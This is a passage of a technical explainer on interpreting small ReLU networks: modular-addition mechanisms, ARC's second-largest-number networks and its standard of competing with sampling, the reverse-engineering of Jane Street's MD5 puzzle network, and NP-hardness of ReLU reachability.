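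Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm. For every pair of inputs, they examined the sums inside all the ReLU neurons of one frequency. In both kinds, two coordinates captured more than 99% of the variation, and the pairs filled a disc, the shape that midpoints produce. This was also true of a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of trained networks, the inputs that activated neurons most strongly had almost the same distribution in the two designs. Another design, which gave the ReLU layer the vectors for a and b side by side without adding them, produced a torus (the surface of a ring) instead, which keeps the two angles separate.

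An earlier paper from the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes all these networks as using one general method. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number modulo 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. A neuron with frequency 12 and p = 59 can't compute an exact remainder because 59 is prime, but it can narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together when we count in steps of five. Other frequencies narrow it down differently, and only the right answer fits them all. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 59, the paper's theorem implies that with five random frequencies, there is a 90% probability that the right answer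 leads by at least a tenth of its score. Most of the transformers that Yip and colleagues trained used three to five frequencies.

These results weaken the claim that attention leads to a wholly different mechanism. But a description general enough to cover every network gives less detail about any one of them, and the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores are real. Whether two explanations count as the same depends on which internal steps they have to match, as with the rival explanations of a single XOR network.

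Tests of the scores alone can't show how a network computes them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that the waves of the Clock formula explain 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza scores, and vice versa, so a fairly good fit to one formula doesn't rule out the other. It therefore applies two stricter tests to networks with p = 31. Adding Pizza terms improved the fit by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 for artificial Pizza scores, and the ratio introduced by Zhong and colleagues was between 0.976 and 0.990. These networks clearly have Clock-like scores. But the model of Yip and colleagues also had scores close to the Clock formula, even though its ReLU layer worked on midpoints.

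### Knowing which transformation to try

Researchers could read these weights because they already knew a symmetry of the task. If a goes up by 1, so does the right answer, wrapping around at the end. Shifting a cosine wave along the numbers in this way changes its phase but not its frequency, so waves are a natural form for the weights, and a Fourier transform is the obvious way to find them.

The symmetry doesn't guarantee that training will produce clean waves. In the main experiments of Zhong and colleagues, only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had circular number vectors by a strict criterion. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that even a network with one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

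Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication used nearly all frequencies at once, and concluded that their algorithm was less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the Fourier transform they used, which suits addition but not multiplication. Multiplication becomes addition if we write each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and get 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers were ordered by exponent, the network's number vectors used only a few frequencies and its neurons fell into clear groups by frequency.

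## Finding the second-largest number: networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Researchers could interpret the modular addition networks partly because they knew which transformation to apply to the weights. Finding the second-largest number in a list is also a simple task, but it doesn't suggest a transformation to try. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on this and other simple tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. It put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but failed.

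### Reading numbers one at a time

The networks for this task are recurrent, which means that they apply the same weights again for each number they read:

h₀ = 0
hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Vhₜ + uxₜ)
scores = Chₙ

Here hₜ is the list of the hidden neurons' outputs after the network has read t numbers. The list u holds each neuron's weight for the new number, and the matrix V holds the weights between neurons. The network has no biases. After the last number, the matrix C converts the neurons' outputs into one score for each position, with positions numbered from 0. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

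For two numbers, we can write out both steps in one line:

h₂ = ReLU(V·ReLU(ux₀) + ux₁)

This is a feedforward ReLU network with one layer per number, except that all the layers have the same weights and each number enters at its own layer. Writing out the steps this way is called unrolling. The unrolled network therefore has activation patterns and linear regions like any other ReLU network. ARC describes three of these networks in detail and measures their accuracy on numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

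| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters (u + V + C) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% |

### Ten parameters

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. Rescaling the neurons doesn't change the function, so we can make their input weights 1 and −1. After rescaling, the trained matrix V has the rows (−a, b) and (c, −d), where a and d are between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1.

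If x₀ is positive, only the first neuron is on after the first step. After the second step, the two neurons output

p = ReLU(x₁ − ax₀)
q = ReLU(cx₀ − x₁)

If x₀ is negative, only the second neuron is on after the first step, and the final outputs are

p = ReLU(x₁ − bx₀)
q = ReLU(dx₀ − x₁)

Given the signs of the output weights, the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is Δ = sq − rp, with r and s positive. Δ should therefore be positive when x₁ is the smaller number and negative when x₀ is. The plane has six regions.

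| x₀ | x₁ | Neurons on | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below ax₀ | q | s(cx₀ − x₁) |
| positive | from ax₀ to cx₀ | p and q | (sc + ra)x₀ − (s + r)x₁ |
| positive | above cx₀ | p | r(ax₀ − x₁) |
| negative | below bx₀ | q | s(dx₀ − x₁) |
| negative | from bx₀ to dx₀ | p and q | (sd + rb)x₀ − (s + r)x₁ |
| negative | above dx₀ | p | r(bx₀ − x₁) |

The answer is always right in the four regions with one neuron on. In the first row, for example, x₁ is below ax₀, so it is below both x₀ and cx₀. So x₁ is the smaller number and Δ is positive, which is correct.

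All the errors lie in the two regions where both neurons are on. In the upper of these two regions in the table, Δ is zero along the line x₁ = kx₀, where k = (sc + ra)/(s + r). The slope k is a weighted average of c, which is at least 1, and a, which is at most 1. A perfect network would need k to be exactly 1. In the trained network, the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹) in both regions.

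The error rate follows from this figure. A line whose slope is off by 1/2,048 makes an angle of 1/4,096 radians with the line x₀ = x₁. The slivers between these lines, one in each region, add up to 1/2,048 radians. For normally distributed inputs, all directions from the origin are equally likely, so the share of errors is 1/2,048 divided by the full circle of 2π, or 1 in 12,868. ARC reports a measured rate of about 1 in 13,000.

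If a, b, c and d all equal 1, the two regions with errors disappear and the network is perfect. ARC's hand-built network has these weights, with (1, −1) and (−1, 1) as the rows of C.

| | Input (2, 1) | Input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| After the first number | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sums at the second step | (−2 + 1, 2 − 1) = (−1, 1) | (−1 + 2, 1 − 2) = (1, −1) |
| After the second number | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
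| Scores | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Answer | position 1 | position 0 |

For any input, its neurons end up as ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), the same pair as in the second XOR network.

### An explanation as an estimate

The figure of 1 in 12,868 is a mechanistic estimate, deduced from the weights alone. ARC proposes that explaining why a trained network performs well amounts to producing such an estimate of its performance. For a network that chooses among ten positions, a very crude estimate would be an accuracy of 10%, which one could guess without looking at the weights. An explanation is better if its estimate is more accurate for the same amount of computing, and ARC uses random sampling as the standard of comparison.

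The explanation of the ten-parameter network is excellent by this measure. It takes a few arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to measure an error rate of 1 in 13,000 to within about 10%.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* contrasts deduction with sampling, using a network that takes strings of n bits. Suppose a rough argument from the network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs checked. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because the structure gives no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. If the network always outputs 1, its weights should contain a reason, and the mechanistic method may answer 1 only once someone has supplied that reason.

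The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* admits that "mechanistic" still has no clear definition. Its working rule is that a mechanistic method never assumes that unseen behaviour, whether of the whole network or of any part, resembles observed behaviour. The method may still pick inputs at random to examine more closely, provided it doesn't treat them as representative.

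### Counting surprise

A second measure, surprise accounting, asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation. The unit is the bit. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling one coin toss carries 1 bit and calling ten in a row carries 10. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

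The first part counts the facts that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. The second counts what is still unlikely given those facts.

Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". There are 256 possible inputs, and each could have given "true" or "false", so without an explanation the surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 · log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of 107. Comparing the two halves of the circuit gate by gate adds another 22 bits to the explanation and shows that one half is the negation of the other. The OR of the two is therefore always true, which removes the remaining 106 bits of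 surprise and brings the total down to 23.

For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts about 40 bits.

| Step | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all ten parameters, and whether the four entries of V are above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the six regions | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in the four regions with one neuron on | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions | 22 |
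| Surprise given the explanation | about 0 |

The tally could be cut to 34 bits. In the regions with one neuron on, the ratio of the coefficients is a, b, c or d, so the 4 bits in the fourth row repeat checks from the second. The output weights also matter only through the two totals r and s, so two signs are enough instead of four.

ARC calls an understanding full if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits. ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits, because it probably had to make the coefficients almost equal in two regions. But ARC judged this figure rather than measuring it, and the definition is hard to apply when nobody can count the bits. The weights still give an upper limit of 320 bits, since the network has ten parameters of 32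 bits each.

This limit explains why a complete list of regions doesn't count as understanding in deeper networks. The analysis above checked six regions one by one, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The unrolled 432-parameter network has 160 ReLUs and ten inputs, for which Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for random weights would give about 3 × 10¹⁵ regions. This figure is only a rough guide, because the estimate wasn't made for networks with repeated weights or missing biases. At 32 bits per parameter, the weights take up 13,824 bits, so an explanation that needs even one check per region would be vastly longer than the network. It would also be far slower than sampling.

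### Thirty-two parameters

ARC considers even the network with four hidden neurons and three inputs too deep for a purely region-by-region explanation. Its researchers looked for approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one calculation replace several. The task itself is symmetric under a change of sign. The second largest of three numbers is also the second smallest, so negating all three leaves the right answer in the same position. If a network treated x and −x almost alike, the analysis of one region would almost fully apply to its mirror image.

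Exploiting a symmetry that holds only approximately saves computing time but makes the estimate less accurate. ARC's researchers produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and take different amounts of computing. They report roughly matching the efficiency of sampling. They also think they more or less have a full understanding by surprise accounting, but call this less clear than for the smaller network. As before, they used the analysis to build a better network by hand, raising the accuracy from 98.5% to 99.99%.

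Such an estimate could be close to one network's accuracy by luck. ARC therefore adds random noise to the weights, enough to change the accuracy considerably, and averages the estimate's squared error over many noisy versions of the network. This also prevents an explanation from succeeding just by stating the right answer for one network.

### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

With 16 neurons and ten numbers, ARC gave up on regions and looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Five turned out to depend almost entirely on the new number and on one another. If we rescale them and round their weights, they follow these rules when the network reads a number x:

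new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)
new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)
new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)
new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

We can work out what they compute using the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. If a is larger, both sides equal a − b; otherwise, both are zero.

Let m be the sum n₂ + n₄ before the network reads x. It can't be negative, so the new n₂ is m. By the identity, the new n₄ is max(x, m) − m, so their new sum is max(x, m). This sum starts at 0 and each larger number replaces it, so it is the largest number so far, or 0 if all have been negative. Neuron 2 holds this running maximum one step late, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number raised it.

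Neuron 7 outputs max(m, x) − x, the running maximum minus the newest number. Neuron 6 outputs max(n₂, x) − x. Because n₂ is one step behind, this maximum leaves out the number just before the newest.

Neuron 1 continues the pattern. Before the network reads x, n₆ and n₇ both subtract the same number, so it cancels in n₆ − n₇. The difference is a maximum that leaves out one number, minus m. Adding n₂ + n₄, which equals m, leaves only the maximum. Reading x then gives a maximum that leaves out the number two places before the newest, minus x. ARC calls maxima like these "leave-one-out".

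The table follows the five neurons, with exact weights, as they read 3, 1, 4 and 2.

| After reading | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, the maximum is 4 and the newest number is 2, so n₇ is 2. Neuron 6 leaves out the 4, so its maximum is 3 and its output is 1. Neuron 1 leaves out the 1, which doesn't change the maximum. Only removing the largest number lowers the maximum, which then drops to the second-largest number. Leave-one-out maxima are therefore useful for the task, but by themselves they give the value of the second-largest number and not its position.

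ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons, which computes the leave-one-out maxima for all ten positions and is 99% accurate. Some of its errors may occur because each maximum includes zero. If fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, which happens for 1.1% of random lists, the second-largest number is negative, and the maximum that should equal it is zero instead.

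### What nobody has explained

Most of the other eleven neurons in the trained network have strong connections to many others, so the same approach doesn't isolate small groups among them. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The hand-built network is larger, and the two may solve the task differently.

Rounding the weights causes a separate problem because the network applies the same weights at every step. Suppose neuron 2's weight on itself were 1.01 instead of 1, and the first of the ten numbers were the largest. The stored maximum would be multiplied by this weight eight times and end up about 8% too high, enough to change the result of close comparisons. ARC hasn't worked out how large such errors are in the real network, and they matter more for neurons that depend on several others.

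As a result, there is no deduced estimate of the accuracy. Sampling is hard to beat here because one run takes only about 2,900 multiplications. A hundred runs take under 300,000 and typically give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true accuracy, 95.3%. If we took the hand-built network as our explanation of the trained one and predicted an accuracy of 99%, we would be off by 3.7 points. Testing the trained network on about 33 random lists would give an equally good estimate.

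ARC has made the comparison into a public challenge. It asks for a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing, on average over noisy versions of the weights. ARC expects a solution to combine the analysis of individual neurons with the use of symmetries, and to do most of the analysis by algorithm instead of by hand.

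### Readers' attempts

Several readers discussed the network in the comments on ARC's post. One of them found that two quantities closely predict what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the other hidden neurons: the running maximum and the second-largest number so far (or zero if that is negative). Their coefficients depended on how long ago the maximum had arrived. The fit accounted for 99.2% of the variation (R² = 0.992), although R² fell to about 0.95 for some subsets.

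For three of the four neurons, the rounded weights predict this result. Neuron 7 always receives the running maximum. Neuron 6 receives the maximum of the numbers read so far, excluding the latest. This is the second-largest number if the latest is the largest, and the largest otherwise. Neuron 1 works the same way one step further back. The result therefore mainly adds information about neuron 8. The reader didn't know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position and hadn't studied the other neurons.

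Another reader, Keane, studied how the network finds the position. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. Disabling almost any neuron lowered accuracy dramatically, so the eleven unexplained neurons do contribute to the output. He describes the hidden state as moving along a spiral as the network reads more numbers, so its angle depends on how long ago a large number arrived. The output weights turn this angle into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size separates the position of the largest number from that of the second largest.

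ARC replied by asking whether he could turn this account into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. This would require him to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them while the network ran.

Keane then found that after a large input, the neurons turn on and off in a fairly stable sequence. When that sequence is known, the remaining steps can be multiplied into a single matrix, as in any linear region. He needs a different matrix for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions, but the matrices have simple effects. When the second-largest number comes before the largest, one direction accounts for 87% to 93% of the variation in the scores. In the opposite order, three directions account for 94% to 98%.

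This is probably the most promising of the partial accounts, because linear steps are easy to analyse. But it only describes the network when its input is two numbers and eight zeros, and the network makes no mistakes on those lists. Its errors on 4.7% of ordinary lists must involve the other eight numbers, so an estimate of its accuracy has to include them. Keane wasn't sure that he had followed the brief.

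The challenge was still open at the end of August 2026, when Hilton (2026) gave a talk about these networks, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*. Hilton described producing estimates that match sampling as a practical intermediate target, but a surprisingly difficult one. Nobody appears to have announced a solution since.

### Where deduction already wins

ARC has beaten sampling on a different kind of network, feedforward networks with many neurons per layer and random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that follows the distribution of the neurons' outputs from layer to layer. For instance, if a neuron's sum has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after the ReLU can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The simplest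 version of the method tracks little more than averages. More detailed versions add the covariances between neurons and then higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

For the same number of arithmetic operations, on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

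The 432-parameter network is a much harder case. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variation in the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the number of neurons per layer and K the highest order of cumulant they track. For four layers of 256 neurons, L/n is 0.016, so each additional order helps greatly. For ten unrolled layers of 16 neurons it is 0.63, so another order would help little even if the weights were random. They list narrow, very deep and trained networks as open problems. The repeated weights add to the difficulty. *Competing with sampling* predicts that even random recurrent networks will be much harder than random feedforward ones, because interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance.

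The practical aim is to estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the disaster directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions from the network's structure can instead estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results. Wu and colleagues tested a milder case, in which the output neuron was on only when its sum exceeded 3. Their method used about as much computing as 5,695 samples and had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities near 1 in 570,000. Estimating such probabilities by sampling 5,695 times is less accurate than guessing zero.

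### Is the standard too strict?

One could object that a person may understand a network well without being able to compete with sampling. The five neurons with running maxima seem to be an example. We know what they compute and why, and the hand-built network shows that the idea works, yet by ARC's standard this knowledge is about as useful as 33 runs. Sampling is also unusually strong on this task because it takes very little compute and the errors are common. ARC mainly wants to outperform sampling where errors are rare, so failure on the 432-parameter network doesn't show that mechanistic estimates will fail where people need them.

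This standard is still less strict than formal proof. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between all parts of a network, even those irrelevant to its behaviour, so its guarantees tend to be loose. The bounds for modular addition, for example, were more than ten times the measured errors. ARC lets an explanation assume that there is no further structure until somebody points some out. Most mathematicians similarly expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. If the assumption turns out to be wrong, the estimate can be revised.

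An estimate also tests whether an explanation is complete, which a good description of single neurons doesn't do. Completeness is also a question for large language models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responded that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does, but a complete picture will be hard to guarantee. In the 432-parameter network, five of 16 neurons have a clear meaning, but nobody can deduce from them how often the network is wrong.

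The other objection is that this standard isn't about human understanding, and ARC largely agrees. *Competing with sampling* expects the explanation of a large network to be written in a formal language. It might be as long as the network and no easier for a person to understand. An algorithm would read it and output the estimate. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. If such an algorithm met the challenge, we might know the network's accuracy without knowing how the network finds the second-largest number.

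Matching sampling is therefore a good test of whether an explanation omits anything that affects the accuracy, but a poor definition of understanding for people who want to grasp the algorithm themselves. For the ten-parameter network, the explanation based on six regions matches sampling and also lets people understand the algorithm. Whether one explanation can do both for a larger trained network is unknown, and ARC hasn't yet managed to match sampling, the easier of the two. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's opinion, says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an estimate has to take account of a network's structure, and that continued failure to find such a case would be a serious warning sign.

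## A network that computes a hash function: when knowing every weight is not enough

People have not managed to explain the 432-parameter network, although it is small. The trading firm Jane Street published a far larger network whose algorithm people did work out, but they didn't learn what they wanted to know from it. This network has 2,721 layers of weights and takes up 1.1 gigabytes, but each of its parts is simple. Its designers chose the weights by hand instead of training them, and every weight is an integer.

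The network takes a text of up to 55 characters and outputs one number. Jane Street released it as a puzzle with all its weights and one example, the text "vegetable dog", for which the output is 0. The output is also 0 for almost every other text, so solvers assumed that they had to find a text with a nonzero output. The usual search method, which changes a text step by step in whatever direction raises the output, fails here because the local linear formula at "vegetable dog" is y = 0. This formula is exact, but it gives no direction to move in.

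### The last two layers

The Jane Street puzzle page suggests starting with the last two layers. Alex, a university student whose solution Jane Street later described, did so and found a test for equality.

Suppose an earlier layer produces an integer v, and we want to know whether it equals a stored integer x. Three neurons and the output weights 1, −2 and 1 are enough:

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

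| v − x | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Beyond the last row, each neuron's output grows by 1 at every step, and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the result stays at 0. The test is exact only for integers. With v − x = 0.5, for example, the result is 0.5.

The network makes this comparison for 16 bytes (integers from 0 to 255), using 48 neurons. The last layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is 1 if all 16 bytes match, 0 if 15 match, and −15 if none match. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's account, gives the output for "vegetable dog" as −15 instead of 0, because it applies no ReLU after the last layer.

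Anyone can read the 16 stored bytes in the biases. The remaining question was which text makes the other 2,719 layers produce them.

### Shrinking the network

Alex first tried to trace smaller circuits by hand, but after some hours gave up and turned the search into an integer program, a set of linear inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each ReLU needs one such unknown, s, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If z is the neuron's sum, a its output and M a number larger than z can ever be in size, the inequalities are

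a ≥ 0
a ≥ z
a ≤ z + M(1 − s)
a ≤ Ms

With s = 1 they force a = z, and with s = 0 they force a = 0. The solver ran without finishing, so Alex looked for ways to make the network smaller without changing its output:

- A neuron that only copies an earlier neuron's output is unnecessary. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the neurons were copies of this kind.
- If a and b are never negative, ReLU(a + 2b) is just a + 2b, so the next layer can take a and b directly. This also requires that the bias isn't negative. ReLU(a + b − 1) has positive weights too, but there the ReLU matters.
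- Two neurons that compute the same thing from the same inputs can become one.

Repeating such steps reduced the network from about 2 million neurons to 75,000. The integer program still didn't finish.

Alex then worked out, layer by layer, the largest value each neuron could reach. Many neurons could only be 0 or 1, which made it practical to use a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes/no values that make a logical formula true. The formula had one yes/no variable for each possible value of each neuron, about 200,000 in all. After a day the solver had cut these to 20,000, and then made no more progress.

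### Recognising the algorithm

After many days, Alex stopped looking at the weights and thought about the puzzle's designer. A solver would probably have handled random weights, so the designer must have chosen a function that is hard to reverse. The best-known examples are hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short, fixed-length string of bytes from which nobody can practically recover the text.

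The layer widths supported this idea, since they formed a pattern that repeated 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and ChatGPT answered that nearly all of them do. This didn't identify the function, so Alex fed texts to the network and compared the values near its end with the outputs of several hash programs. Only MD5, which produces 16 bytes, matched.

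For texts of 32 characters or more, the network's result differed from MD5. Alex had another AI model, Gemini, write out the MD5 algorithm, matched the algorithm's variables to neurons block by block, and traced the error to the first seven layers. MD5 uses the text's length in bits, stored as bytes. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, and because a byte can't hold more than 255, the correct bytes are 128, 1, 0 and 0 (128 + 1 · 256 = 384). The network stores 384, 0, 0 and 0. When it later converts the 384 into binary digits, it gets seven ones and a "digit" of 130, since 130 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 384.

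Alex spent two days on this error, hoping it would make the hash reversible. It didn't, and Jane Street replied that the error was unintentional. The designers had chosen every weight and still didn't know exactly which function the network computed. "It computes MD5" is a good explanation that passed every test on short texts, but it is wrong for almost half of the permitted lengths.

Alex eventually guessed the answer, using small hints in the puzzle's text and code that it was two lowercase English words separated by a space. The 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words didn't include it, but pairs from a longer list did. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, the answer is "bitter lesson", after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

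### What came from the weights

| Finding | Source |
|---|---|
| The network compares 16 bytes with stored ones | weights, with a hint about where to look |
| The values of the stored bytes | weights |
| The network repeats one computation many times | weights |
| The computation is MD5 | knowledge of hash functions, then tests on sample texts |
| The error for long texts | weights, compared with the known algorithm |
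| The answer has two English words | hints in the puzzle |
| The words themselves | a word list and trial and error |

The second solver claims to recover the message "directly from the weights", but also gets only the 16 bytes from them. The solver then finds the message by trying a list of phrases related to Sutton's essay, the first of which is correct. This search takes about a second if you already suspect the answer.

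The account also claims, without showing it, that "bitter lesson" is the only text that passes. This is almost certainly false. MD5 has 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte outputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and there are about 2 × 10⁶¹ texts of 31 printable characters. If MD5 spreads these texts evenly over the outputs, about 6 × 10²² of them produce the stored bytes, but finding one by trial and error would take about 10³⁸ attempts.

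The same assumption gives a mechanistic estimate of about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the probability that a random text passes, whereas any sample we could feasibly test would give an estimate of zero. We can therefore have the network's weights, a short description of its algorithm and a plausible estimate of how often it outputs 1, and still not know a single text that produces that output.

### Logic gates from ReLUs

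Alex's solvers failed on one network, and better ones might have got further. There is also a general reason to expect that no solver works quickly on every ReLU network. It rests on the fact that ReLUs can compute logic. For inputs that are 0 or 1:

NOT a = 1 − a
a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)
a OR b OR c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The ReLU in the OR gate keeps the result at 1 when more than one input is 1. Together these gates can build any digital circuit, including one that adds binary numbers. When we add two binary digits a and b, the carried digit is a AND b, and the remaining digit is a + b − 2ReLU(a + b − 1), which is the first XOR network from earlier. MD5 uses addition that wraps around, and Jane Street's designers needed about 20 layers for each such adder. The trained networks for modular addition solved a similar task with cosine waves, so someone expecting one mechanism would not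 have recognised the other.

Katz and colleagues used such gates to connect ReLU networks with the best-known hard problem in computer science, satisfiability. It asks whether any choice of yes/no values makes a given formula true. A small example is

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

Each bracket becomes an OR gate, and the network adds up the results:

y = [1 − ReLU(c − a − b)] + [1 − ReLU(a − c − d)]

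If only a is 1, the second bracket is false and y = 1. If a and c are 1, both brackets are true and y = 2. The formula can therefore be true exactly when the network can output 2. With four variables we can try all 16 combinations, but each additional variable doubles that number.

Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A proposed solution to Jane Street's puzzle is also quick to check, since testing a phrase takes one run of the network. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for solving any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Katz and colleagues concluded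 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions and produces an output that meets others.

### Repairing the proof

The claim is right, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the argument. A ReLU network accepts 0.5 as readily as 0 or 1, so the proof has to keep the inputs close to 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues did this with an extra part that computes

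ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0 and the input passes. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced this part with |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1 and needs just two ReLUs.

The other gap is that an input can serve as a quickly checkable solution only if writing it down doesn't take an enormous number of digits, and Katz and colleagues hadn't shown this. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead, since a linear program can quickly check whether a given pattern contains a suitable input. The same argument shows that the problem is easy if the number of ReLUs is limited in advance, because we can try every pattern and the time grows only moderately with the rest of the problem.

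Sälzer and Lange also showed how little a network needs for the problem to be hard. One hidden layer and one output are enough, even if the conditions only limit each input and the output separately. For the formula above, with all inputs between 0 and 1, the network is

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| + |d − ½| − ReLU(c − a − b) − ReLU(a − c − d)

Each of the first four terms is at most ½, and reaches ½ only when its input is 0 or 1. The last two terms reduce the total unless both brackets are true. So y can equal 2 only if the formula can be true. The construction needs two hidden neurons for each variable and one for each bracket, so this network has ten.

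In a separate theorem about deeper networks, Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is still NP-hard when all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

A decision rule holds for every input exactly when no input leads to a forbidden answer, so checking the rule means determining whether such an input exists. Wurm's result about extracted rules is similar for this reason.

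### Counting pieces and comparing networks

Depth does matter for other questions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) compares six definitions of a linear region. Two count activation patterns, and the other four count flat pieces of the function, regardless of which neurons produce them.

With one hidden layer, we can quickly tell whether the function has more than one piece. We group the neurons that switch along the same line and check whether their creases cancel. They cancel in ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), which equals z and has a single piece, but not in ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which equals |z|. But counting all the pieces is #P-hard under all six definitions, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a satisfiability problem.

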